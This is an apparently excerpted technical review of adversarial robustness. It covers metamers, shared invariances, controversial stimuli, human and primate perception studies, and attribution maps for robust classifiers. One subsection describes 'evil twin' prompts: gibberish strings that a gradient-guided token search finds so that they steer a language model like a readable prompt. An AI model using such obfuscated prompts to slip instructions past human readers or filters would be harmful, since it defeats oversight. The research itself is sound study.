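In a robust ResNet-50, the images ended up further from the reference in pixel distance than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. Maximising the distance from the reference in the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer the pose or number of objects. An analyst can therefore study simple and abstract invariances separately by choosing where to measure the distance.

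Twenty-five people then sorted such images into 12 categories. Images from the robust network, which had been trained against ℓ2 attacks, were easier to recognise than the standard network's at every layer. The gap narrowed with depth, because recognition fell for the robust network and rose for the standard one. For a network trained against ℓ∞ attacks, other robust networks recognised images from deeper layers at least as well as those from shallow layers. So the choice of norm in adversarial training seems to affect which invariances a network learns, at least when other networks are used to measure them.

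These images are only approximately invariant, since the unit's activation fell by 34% on average. Tausani and colleagues accept some loss of activation in exchange for greater distance from the reference image, whereas Feather and colleagues discard poor matches. The generator also keeps the images close to natural ones. The standard network's images lacked the fine noisy patterns that usually appear when its units are maximised directly, so this search is likely to miss the noise-like invariances that metamers reveal. A metamer search is the better test of whether a layer preserves an object, while Stretch-and-Squeeze is better at showing which recognisable changes a particular unit tolerates.

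### Scoring the invariances that two networks share

Metamers can also be used to compare networks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2022, called STIR, for "similarity through inverted representations". To find out how far network A shares the invariances of network B, build a metamer X′ for B from each image in a set X. Then feed both sets to A and compare its activations:

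STIR(A | B) = CKA(A(X), A(X′))

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures the similarity between two sets of activations on a scale from 0 to 1. If A also ignores the changes that B ignores, its activations for X and X′ are the same and the score is 1.

The score depends on the direction of the comparison. Suppose A is the linear classifier, which keeps only 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and B keeps both x₁ and x₂. B ignores nothing, so its metamers are copies of the originals and STIR(A | B) is 1. In the other direction, A's metamer of (3, 1) could be (1.88, 1.84), which B easily distinguishes from the original, so STIR(B | A) can be much lower. A score of 1 may therefore mean only that B ignores very little. CKA is also unaffected by any shift common to all the activations, so a score of 1 does not guarantee that A's activations are the same for each metamer and its original.

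Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) examined this asymmetry in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*. They used 80 image networks from 15 architecture families to predict brain responses to photographs, then made metamers that preserved the predictions of a whole family. On a scale where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images, the metamers had a mean error of 0.09 within their own family and 0.41 in others. By their measure, 91% of the imbalance between the two directions came from general tendencies of the families. Some families produced metamers that worked for many others, and some had predictions that were preserved by metamers from almost any family. A single high score between two networks may therefore reveal little about that pair.

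If robust networks share invariances, findings from one may apply to others. In 2022 Jones and colleagues reported that robust networks trained on ImageNet had very similar representations, and summed this up as "if you've trained one you've trained them all". In October 2025 Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the claim on more datasets, using four similarity measures and the networks' predictions.

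Different robust networks gave the same label to an ordinary photograph less often than different standard networks did, and this agreement kept falling as robustness rose. Their representations became more similar on ImageNet, but on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four measures showed a significant trend.

The results were more consistent on inverted images, which are metamers that start from a photograph of another class. On every dataset, as robustness rose, networks gave each other's inverted images more similar representations and labels. Some of this increase is expected, given how the images look. A standard network's inverted image looks like its starting photograph, so another network is likely to give it that photograph's label, whereas a robust network's inverted image contains visible parts of the target, which other networks can recognise.

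Klabunde and colleagues also traced much of the disagreement over ordinary photographs to the final classification layer. When they replaced this layer in each of the most robust ImageNet networks with a new one trained on the same representations, the networks agreed with each other more often, even though they were less accurate. Robust networks trained on ImageNet therefore extract similar information but turn it into labels in different ways. If one such network has a feature, it is reasonable to guess that another does too, but the feature's effect on the second network's predictions has to be measured separately.

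### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

A metamer is one member of a set of images that a network treats alike. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tried to measure how far a whole set extends. For each class, the set contains every possible image that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. They sample the set in four steps.

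1. Draw each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image at random between 0 and 1.
2. Follow the gradient to raise the log-probability of the class, and clip any number that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
3. Stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9.
4. Repeat, up to a million times, and compute the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions.

The effective dimension, or participation ratio, is then (Σλ)² / Σλ². Three directions with equal variance give 3, while variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4.

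For a standard network, samples from each class had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while real CIFAR-10 photographs of a class had about 10. A second estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the effective dimension was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

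Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every point, so any photograph is near some image that the network confidently assigns to any other class. In a simplified model where the set is an ellipsoid of dimension d placed at random in D dimensions, the expected squared distance from a random point to the set is at least (D − d)/6. For D = 3,072, this bound falls from about 512 when d is small to 0 when d equals D.

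Two predictions were tested on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. More robust networks had lower effective dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust. Samples also had to move further from their starting noise in networks with lower dimensions. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. These came from the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as a deer from a class with an effective dimension of 80.

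However, the starting noise is itself high-dimensional. For N samples of noise with equal variance in D directions, the participation ratio is about D / (1 + D/N). With a million samples, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet, almost exactly the figures for the standard networks. Those networks reach 90% confidence after a very small change to the noise, so the samples keep nearly all of the noise's spread.

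The paper does not control for this and reports no dimension for the starting noise. Salvatore and colleagues also sampled starting from photographs of other classes, and found that the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but closely related to them. They report only the distances for these samples, not their dimension. A tiny change to a photograph is also enough for a standard network, so these samples should keep the spread of the photographs. The same network and class would then score nearer 10 than 3,060.

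The sampler does not force a high dimension, since the same procedure gives 250 for robust networks, where the pixels have to move a long way. But the link between dimension and distance is partly automatic, because a sample that moves further keeps less of the noise it started from. The fixed threshold of 90% adds to the difference between robust and standard networks. Standard networks often give correctly classified test images a probability above 95%, while robust networks typically give them only 60% to 70%, so a sample has to be more extreme than an ordinary photograph to reach the threshold on a robust network.

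The two dimensions also describe different things. The figure of 10 describes the photographs in a dataset, while the network's region includes every possible image above the threshold. Strictly speaking, that region has all 3,072 dimensions in every network, however robust, because a network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so any image above the threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. The set of images that people would call a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions, since faint noise in any direction leaves a photograph of a cat recognisable.

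The distances are better evidence than the dimensions. They show that a standard network assigns almost any noise image to any class with high confidence after a tiny change, and that a robust network requires a much larger change. To attribute a dimension to the network, a study would need to start sampling from several kinds of image and report the dimension of each starting set alongside that of the samples.

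### Unreadable prompts with the same effect

Language models have something like metamers too. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2024) describes strings that look like gibberish but lead a language model to respond much as it does to an ordinary prompt. The search first has the model generate a set of responses to the original prompt p*. It then looks for a string p that makes those responses as likely as possible, which amounts to minimising

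the average over responses r to p* of [ log P(r | p*) − log P(r | p) ]

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero only if the two prompts give every response the same probability. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so the search can't change a token slightly, as it could change the value of a pixel. Instead, it uses gradients to choose which token swaps to try, and keeps those that lower the average. Some of the resulting strings also worked on models that weren't used in the search.

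The match is looser than for an image metamer because it covers only the model's responses, not its internal activations, and only the kinds of response in the sample. Two prompts that produce similar first answers could still lead to different behaviour later in a conversation.

*Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such strings contain information that other models can use. The team rewrote a set of training instructions as unreadable strings and fine-tuned several models on them. On ordinary instructions, these models did about as well as models fine-tuned on the readable originals, with an average win rate of 49.7% on a standard benchmark. The design resembles the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

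Duan and colleagues found that models pick out the relevant words in these strings from the surrounding noise and infer the rest from context, which partly explains why the strings work. To that extent, the model ignores word order and filler, and a person who knew which words to keep might also recover some of the meaning. A simple control would be to delete the apparent noise and see whether the remaining words, in any order, have the same effect. If they do, the string is a scrambled version of the prompt; otherwise, the model is also using tokens that mean nothing to people.

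## Testing whether robust models judge images as people do

Several methods in the earlier sections use a robust model as a stand-in for a human observer. Zaher and colleagues, for example, measured how much a counterfactual changes an image by comparing a robust network's activations. People recognise a robust model's metamers more easily than a standard model's, which gives this practice some support. But a good stand-in must also categorise images as people do, including images that an optimiser has changed.

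### Changing what people report seeing

The strongest behavioural evidence comes from *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). They used PGD on a ResNet-50 to change photographs from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and fish. Some changes were designed only to move the model away from the correct category, and others to move it to a chosen one. Each of 119 people saw images for 200 milliseconds and picked one of the nine categories.

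Most tests used ℓ2 budgets of up to 30, much larger than those in earlier sections. A change of size 30, spread evenly, would shift each number in the image by about 20 intensity levels out of 255. That is still small compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, about 130, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects what people report.

Image changes of ℓ2 size 30, computed on a robust model trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, led people to report a different category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size computed on a standard ResNet-50 had almost no effect. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same size limit, didn't work either, so the effect depends on the specific changes computed on the robust model. The targeted attack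 also worked on photographs from other sources (51% to 55%) and on images that started as pure noise (70%).

People were less sensitive than the models, typically needing about twice the perturbation to be disrupted as much as a second robust network trained from a different random start. A model trained at a perturbation budget of 1 steered people less well, and models trained with ℓ∞ attacks were significantly weaker at steering them than those trained with ℓ2 attacks.

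### Vision away from the centre of gaze

People see less detail away from the point they are looking at. One common account is that peripheral vision keeps the texture of each region but loses the exact arrangement of its parts. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, tested whether a robust network loses similar information. Starting from noise, they made metamers of photographs, which are images that produce nearly the same activations as the originals, in this case in a late layer of a robust or a standard ResNet-50. Twelve people kept their eyes on a central point while three images appeared off to the side, one after another, and then picked the odd one out.

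Images from the standard network were easy to tell from the originals at every distance from the centre of gaze. For the robust network's images, performance fell with distance and came close to chance a little beyond 30 degrees. Images from an established texture model of peripheral vision gave a similar curve.

Some of that similarity comes from the design, because Harrington and Deza tuned the texture model to distort images about as much as the robust network did. Their participants also compared images without naming what was in them. The experiment is therefore evidence of a similar loss of detail, but it doesn't test whether people and the network put images in the same categories.

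### Controlling neurons in monkey visual cortex

Other teams have looked for the same correspondence in the brain. They record from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. The procedure usually takes two days. On the first day, the team records a monkey's neural responses to photographs at sites that each usually pick up several neurons. Overnight, it fits a weighted sum of a network's activations to each site's responses and computes image changes that should alter them. On the second day, it shows the monkey the changed images.

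In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) repeated such a cycle for six days with a robust ResNet-50 and 21 sites. Relative to their normal range of responses, the sites were about ten times less sensitive to perturbations than units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two robust networks. The neurons' true sensitivity could be higher, because the attacks on them relied on an approximate model.

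Guo and colleagues altered photographs from the category a site responded to least, using an ℓ2 budget of 10, and raised the site's response to 310 spikes per second on average. Photographs from the category it responded to most produced 216. The fact that the attacks transferred suggests that neurons and robust networks share some features, which equal sensitivity alone would not show.

Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, tried to control several neural sites at once, for instance by raising the activity of one without changing the others. They ran six experiments on three monkeys, usually with about ten sites. The intended shift was typically 2.7σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a site's responses to natural photographs. A site's normal range is roughly 4σ. They report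 that the intended shift was 2.6 times as large as the side effects, or 4.9 times after averaging over images.

This ratio makes the control look more selective than it was, because the reported side effect is an average per direction. With ten sites, there are nine directions other than the intended one, so the combined side effect is √9 = 3 times the reported figure, or about 3.1σ, which is slightly more than the intended shift.

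The model also predicted stronger and cleaner effects than the monkeys showed. But selectivity still fell to a fifth of the prediction in a simulation that replaced the neurons with units from the model, so much of the shortfall could come from errors in fitting the model to the sites rather than from a mismatch in features.

Gaziv and colleagues used only a robust model, so their results can't show whether robust training helped. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a robust ResNet-50 with a standard one. The two predicted neural responses to natural photographs about equally well. The team then used each network to change ten photographs in eleven steps, intended to range from suppressing a recording site's response to enhancing it. The correlation between intended and measured responses averaged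 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one in the first monkey, and 0.711 and 0.308 in the second. The data came from only five sites per monkey, all in regions that respond to faces.

Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, reports the same pattern in a larger study of five macaques, ten pretrained networks and three visual areas. Most of the networks predicted responses to natural photographs about equally well, but the adversarially trained ResNet and vision transformer controlled neurons most consistently.

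### How a good predictor can fail at control

Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) explain this with a linear model in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Natural photographs vary a lot in some features and very little in others, such as fine-grained patterns. Because the latter vary so little, a fitted model can give one of them far too much weight without predicting much worse on these photographs.

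Suppose a neuron responds only to x₁, which has a standard deviation of 1 across photographs. A fine pattern x₂ varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a fitted model predicts x₁ + 3x₂, its predictions have a correlation of 0.96 with the neuron's response. To raise the prediction, an optimiser moves along the weights (1, 3), so a step of length 1 changes (x₁, x₂) by (0.32, 0.95). This raises the prediction by 3.2 while raising the neuron's response by only 0.32.

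The same model would do well at judging images generated from a better model. If those images differ only in x₁, its wrong weight on x₂ makes no difference. Wang and colleagues report that some networks whose own images failed to drive neurons could still predict which images from other networks would drive them. A model can therefore look well aligned with the brain or with people until someone optimises images against its own errors.

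### Images on which two models disagree

Controversial stimuli are images made to find such errors. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, define them as inputs that draw clearly different responses from two or more models. For models A and B and classes a and b, a simple score is

min{ p_A(a | x), p_B(b | x) }

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that A gives to class a for image x. If A gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and B gives "3" a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8. If B also favours "7" and gives "3" only 0.05, the score is 0.05. An optimiser changes the image to raise the score.

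An ordinary adversarial example is a special case in which a person takes the place of one of the models. The attacker has to assume that the person still sees the original object, which becomes doubtful when the change is large. Two models that disagree can't both be right, so testing them against each other doesn't require this assumption.

Accurate models agree on almost all ordinary test images, so these images rarely distinguish between them. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives an example using six models of perceived face similarity. The early layers of different models made similar predictions on randomly sampled faces, but on faces optimised to make the models disagree, every layer's predictions were clearly distinct from those of all the other models.

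Golan and colleagues first tried the method on small images. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images of handwritten digits and 100 ordinary ones, and the researchers compared these ratings with the outputs of nine models. Images made using a model with ℓ2 adversarial training showed traces of digits, and people tended to read these as that model did. The best predictor of people's ratings was a generative model, which learns what each digit looks like as well as how to tell digits apart.

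Many of the images did not look like any digit. A model that confidently classifies such an image as a 7 is wrong, but the error is weak evidence of where the model's boundary between 7s and 3s lies.

### Four robust classifiers against 60 people

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, applied the method to full-size ImageNet classifiers, using an image generator to keep the images recognisable. They tested two convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), all trained against ℓ∞ attacks that change each pixel value by at most 4 intensity levels out of 255.

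1. Pick two of the classifiers and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Assign one class to each classifier.
2. Draw 22 candidate inputs for BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet. Each input consists of 128 random numbers and two more that set the mixture of the two classes.
3. Generate the images, and compute −log p_A(a) − log p_B(b) for each. This is low when both classifiers are confident of their assigned classes.
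4. Move the search towards the best candidates, and repeat for up to 500 rounds.
5. Run the search from eight random starts, and keep the three images with the highest controversy score.

There were three images for each combination of six classifier pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in total. The search needs no gradients, so it would also work on a model that analysts can reach only through an online interface, as long as the model returns probabilities.

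Sixty people judged 168 images each, and every image received ten judgements. For each image, they chose between its two assigned labels, without a time limit, and marked the choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The table shows how well different predictors matched an individual person's choices.

| Predictor | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The four classifiers | Made to target the classifier in question | 48.6–51.3% |
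| Majority of nine other people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| The four classifiers | Made with pairs of the other three | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2%, mean 67.3% |
| One other person | All 1,008 | Mean 81.3% |

### What the chance-level result means

The design guarantees that the figures in the first row average close to 50%, so that average is not evidence that the classifiers performed at chance. On each image the two targeted classifiers favour opposite labels and the person has to choose one of them, so every choice agrees with exactly one classifier. The four reported figures, 51.3%, 50.8%, 49.3% and 48.6%, average exactly 50%.

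Only the differences between the four classifiers' scores could vary. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. A single classifier with human-like boundaries would therefore have stood out, and none did. But four classifiers that matched people almost everywhere would also have tied at about 50% if each made a few errors of its own, because the optimiser searches for those errors. The first row therefore doesn't show how common the errors are.

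The classifiers also stayed near 50% on choices that people marked as certain and on images where all ten people agreed, but these results need the same caution because the design pulls the average to 50% there too. For each unanimous image, however, one of two robust classifiers favoured the label that all ten people rejected, so the errors are not confined to ambiguous images.

The comparison with the 17 other classifiers is fairer, because nobody had optimised the images against them or against the participants. These classifiers agreed with a person 14 percentage points less often than another person did (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Those with higher accuracy under attack were not significantly closer to people. The 17 classifiers also agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they don't share a consistent pattern of judgements that an analyst could learn to correct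 for.

Even this gap comes from unusually hard images. Each image misled at least one robust classifier, and similar networks probably share some of their errors. The 17 had the same kind of training as the four, and several had related architectures. The gap could be much smaller on ordinary photographs.

### Two labels and a generator

Having to choose between two labels also affects people's answers. Someone who sees neither a lion nor a race car still has to pick one, and ten people might agree because a patch of colour is vaguely lion-like. The confidence ratings partly ease this worry, since about 93% of the choices marked as certain matched the majority choice of the other people. A "neither" option would have shown directly how many images people recognised. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's nine categories had no such option either, though random guessing could explain much less of their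 result.

The generator affects which disagreements the search can find. BigGAN mixes the two classes, so an image may contain the texture of one object and the outline of another. People and classifiers could then detect the same cues but disagree about which matters more. BigGAN also produces images of 128 by 128 pixels, which the researchers enlarged for the classifiers. Any side effects of the enlargement might influence a classifier more than a person. Measuring agreement on BigGAN images that nobody had optimised would separate the generator's effect from the search's.

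In another respect, the generator makes the test easier for the classifiers, because it rules out most noise-like images. Earlier tests with controversial stimuli showed that many models are weak on such images.

### Why steering can work when boundaries differ

A model can steer people's judgements if its features only partly overlap with theirs, but it needs much closer agreement to share their category boundaries. Suppose a person's judgement follows the linear classifier from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, and a robust model uses 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5. A step of length 1 along the model's weights, (0.8, 0.6), raises the person's score by 4.8, almost as much as the best possible step of that length, which raises it by 5. In an experiment like that of Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, the model would therefore steer this person very well.

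At the point (4, −3), however, the model's score is 2 and the person's is −5, so they give opposite labels. At (10, −9), the scores are 8 and −11, and both are more confident. Searching for controversial images means looking for such points. Steering would still work with much less overlap. If the two sets of weights were equally long but 60 degrees apart, steering would take twice as large a change.

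Adversarial training also has little direct influence on decision boundaries far from photographs. An ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels allows an ℓ2 change of at most about 6 in an image of this size, while typical photographs are about 130 apart. Reznik and colleagues point out that the training objective does not constrain the model outside the small neighbourhood around each photograph, even though people still categorise many images there consistently.

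The two lines of evidence also concern different models. ℓ2-trained models steered people's judgments best, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found ℓ∞-trained models much less effective, but Reznik and colleagues tested only ℓ∞-trained models. Running the controversial-image test on the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50 that steered people best would show how much of the apparent conflict comes from the choice of norm.

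### When a robust model can stand in for a person

A robust model is a reasonable tool for proposing image changes that people are likely to notice, especially if it was trained with ℓ2 attacks. It is unreliable for checking whether those changes worked, because the optimiser may have exploited the model's errors. People should judge at least a sample of the results. A second robust model with a different architecture can screen the rest, but it may share some of the first model's errors.

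Before relying on a robust model to label or compare images, an analyst should measure how well it agrees with people on the kind of image the task will produce.

1. Draw about 200 images from the actual procedure, including any that an optimiser has changed.
2. Have several people label each one, with "neither" as an option.
3. Calculate how often the model agrees with a person and how often two people agree with each other, on the same images.
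4. Do the same for a standard model, to see whether robust training makes a difference.

With 200 images, the standard error of each agreement rate is about three percentage points, so a 14-point gap would be clear. If the model agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, it can label further images from the same source. A new generator, attack or set of categories needs a new sample, because agreement on one kind of image may not carry over to another.

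## Attributing predictions with robustly trained models

An attribution scores each value in the original input by how much it mattered to the prediction, whereas a counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change to flip the prediction. For an image, the scores form a saliency map. Maps from standard networks are often noisy, while those from robust networks tend to follow the object's outline, so some researchers recommend adversarial training to make classifiers easier to explain. Whether the cleaner maps are better explanations depends on why they are cleaner and which model they describe.

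### Input gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, ∇f(x), which gives the rate at which the class score f changes as each number in the input increases. For the linear classifier from the first section, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, the gradient is (3, 4) at every input.

A gradient describes only very small changes. Take the score min(x, 1) at x = 2. The gradient there is zero, although raising x from 0 to 1 produced the entire score. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′, often a black image, to the input:

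IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average, for t from 0 to 1, of ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Along the path from a baseline of 0, the gradient of min(x, 1) is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Integrated gradients always add up to f(x) − f(x′). For the linear classifier at (3, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) gives attributions of 9 and 4, which sum to 13, the difference between the scores 8 and −5.

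The choice of baseline matters because any number that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. A baseline of (3, 0) would give scores of (0, 4) for the same input and classifier. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) give examples with photographs of dogs, where more of the dog's pixels get a nonzero score when the baseline is the opposite colour to the dog.

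A third method, SmoothGrad, averages the input gradient over many noisy copies of the input.

### Why ℓ∞ training favours sparse gradients

In a linear classifier with weights w, the worst ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε lowers the score of the correct class by ε‖w‖₁, so each unit of weight lowers the score by ε, whichever feature it is on. If the label y is +1 or −1, a unit of weight on feature i also adds y·xᵢ to that score on average. Putting weight on a feature therefore raises the average worst-case score only if the average of y·xᵢ is larger than ε.

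Suppose ε is 8/255, or about 0.03, and the averages for two features are 0.5 and 0.02. Each unit of weight on the first feature adds 0.47 to the average score under attack, and each unit on the second takes away 0.01. Training pushes the second weight to zero. (The usual loss gives more influence to examples that the model handles badly, but the same threshold applies to the reweighted average.)

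An ℓ2 attack has no such threshold. Its penalty is ε‖w‖₂, and if the first weight is 1, raising the second from 0 to 0.1 lengthens the weight vector by only 0.005. This adds about 0.00015 to the penalty, less than the gain of 0.002, so the weak feature keeps a small weight.

Sparse weights mean a sparse gradient, but a linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so this cannot explain a map that follows the object from one photograph to the next. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, extended the argument to two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. The networks in their theorem minimise a sum of three terms:

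1. the ordinary loss,
2. the average distance by which the worst perturbation within ε moves the score towards the wrong class,
3. λ times the weight decay.

The number of training examples n and the number of neurons grow without limit, while ε and λ shrink to zero at linked rates. For instance, there could be n neurons, with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3). Lunk and colleagues proved that a subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it has the smallest value of

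average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data + α × complexity of f

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and the complexity is the smallest weight decay penalty with which a very wide network could represent f. For a linear classifier, the sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂. In general, the norm on the gradient is the dual of the attack's norm, so ℓ2 attacks would give an ℓ2 penalty, which does not favour zeros in the gradient.

The theorem assumes one hidden layer, a budget that shrinks to zero, training that finds the true minimum, and data at every point of the input region. Image classifiers do not meet these assumptions. Photographs, for example, fill only a tiny part of pixel space. The second term exactly matches the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues only for particular losses, although the two gave very similar results on CIFAR-10. A small average ℓ1 norm does not guarantee zeros in any one map, since a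 network can lower the average by having small gradients everywhere.

Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ∞ budgets and also examined published ResNet50 networks for ImageNet. As the budget rose, the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient fell and a larger share of its entries lay below a fixed threshold. That share is a poor measure of sparsity, because dividing a gradient of (3, 4) by ten puts both entries below a threshold of 0.5 without changing how the map looks. They therefore also report Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm and does not change when the gradient is rescaled. It is about 0.03 for (3, 4) and 1 for (5, 0). As the linear argument predicts, Hoyer sparsity also rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but not with ℓ2 adversarial training or more weight decay. Even small budgets that hardly affected clean accuracy made gradients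 sparser.

### Gradients and nearby decision boundaries

ℓ2-trained networks also have maps that people find clear, so sparsity cannot be the whole reason. Wang and colleagues offer a geometric one. In a linear classifier, the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary and so gives the shortest way across it. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions, and the gradient at an input describes only the region that contains it. If the nearest boundary lies in another region, the gradient may point towards the extension of a boundary that does not exist there.

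This error is small if the gradient changes slowly. Suppose that moving a distance r from the input changes the gradient by at most λr (a different λ from the one above), and that the nearest boundary is at distance d, within the range where this bound holds. The gradient at the input then differs from the one at the boundary by at most λd.

To test the account, Wang and colleagues ran several attacks on each image, kept the closest adversarial example as an estimate of the nearest boundary point, and compared the gradient there with the gradient at the image. On ImageNet, the average distance between the two gradients was 8.48 for a standard ResNet50, 1.61 and 2.25 for two ℓ∞-trained versions, and 0.41 for one trained with ℓ2 attacks. These distances exaggerate how much more closely the gradients' directions agree in robust networks, because those networks have smaller gradients and two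 short vectors cannot be far apart. Comparing angles would have avoided this problem.

The more useful product of this work is boundary-based integrated gradients, an attribution method that needs no retraining. It uses the closest adversarial example as the baseline. For the linear classifier at (3, 1), the nearest boundary point is (2.04, −0.28), so the attributions are 0.96 × 3 = 2.88 for x₁ and 1.28 × 4 = 5.12 for x₂. They sum to 8, the full score. x₂ now receives more than x₁, whereas x₁ received more than twice as much as x₂ with the baseline (0, 0).

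On a standard ResNet50, this method placed 54% of the attribution inside a human-drawn box around the object, compared with 50% for integrated gradients with an ordinary baseline and 55% for SmoothGrad. It did far better on the share of attributions inside the box that are positive (0.87 compared with 0.51), but the way the method works gives it an advantage on this measure. In a linear classifier, the step from the boundary to the input has the same sign as the weights, so every attribution is positive or zero whatever the image contains.

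### Sensitivity to changes that photographs never show

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) treats photographs as points on a curved surface, or manifold, in pixel space, because photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. Any small change to a photograph is the sum of a change along the surface, which leads to another plausible photograph, and a change perpendicular to it, which adds something like static.

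They proved that for small random noise, the share of a model's response that comes from the part of the noise perpendicular to the surface equals the share of the squared gradient that points off the surface. Suppose each photograph consists of two numbers, and all photographs lie on the line x₂ = 0. If a score has gradient (3, 4), then 16/25, or 64%, of its squared gradient points off the line. With a gradient of (3, 0.4), the share is under 2%. A model that barely responds to static therefore has a gradient that lies mostly along the surface, so the gradient looks like a difference between photographs.

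Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but it particularly reduces sensitivity to changes that move an input off the surface where the data lie. Srinivas and colleagues argue that this happens because accuracy depends only on the model's behaviour along that surface. Training can therefore reduce sensitivity off the surface without lowering accuracy, which it can't do along the surface. They prove a version of this for linear models and rely on experiments for neural networks.

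In those CIFAR-10 experiments, they estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them. As they strengthened robust training, sensitivity off the surface fell first, while sensitivity along it barely changed. Past a certain point, sensitivity along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. They compared the gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more probable images. The resemblance was greatest at intermediate robustness, so strengthening robust training does not keep improving the maps.

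The diffusion model is an imperfect standard because it models every part of an image, including backgrounds irrelevant to the label. The theory predicts more specifically that the gradient of the best possible classifier lies entirely on the parts that carry information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues tested this by adding an irrelevant letter "A" to images of handwritten digits. A normally trained network was already less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and a robust network was much less sensitive still. In ImageNet, however, backgrounds often predict the class. Water is informative about ducks, for example, so by this account a good gradient should highlight it.

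### Clean, stable and faithful maps

A map can be clean, stable or faithful without being the other two. It is clean if it is sparse or pleasing to look at, stable if small input changes that don't affect the prediction don't affect the map either, and faithful if it highlights the features the model used. A program that traced the edges in every photograph would produce clean, stable maps without consulting a classifier. This problem also occurs in practice. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) describes earlier work which found that several popular methods with attractive maps produce much the same map after the network's weights are randomised. Plain input gradients passed that check.

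An attribution map can also be faithful when the model relies on the wrong features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, point out that a network can keep a stable map under attack and still rely on a spurious feature. If a classifier recognises ducks by the water, a faithful map will highlight the water. Their training method penalises attributions outside a reference region, which might stop the classifier from relying on the water. But a network could also satisfy the penalty by changing its gradients while making the same predictions, so an analyst would still need to test whether the water affects the predictions, for example by adding noise to it.

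### Testing faithfulness by retraining

An obvious way to test an attribution is to delete the pixels it highlights and check how the prediction changes. But images with holes are unlike the network's training images, so the holes alone may lower its accuracy. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by training new networks on the altered images.

1. Train a network, and rank the pixels of every image by the size of the input gradient.
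2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images altered in the same way.
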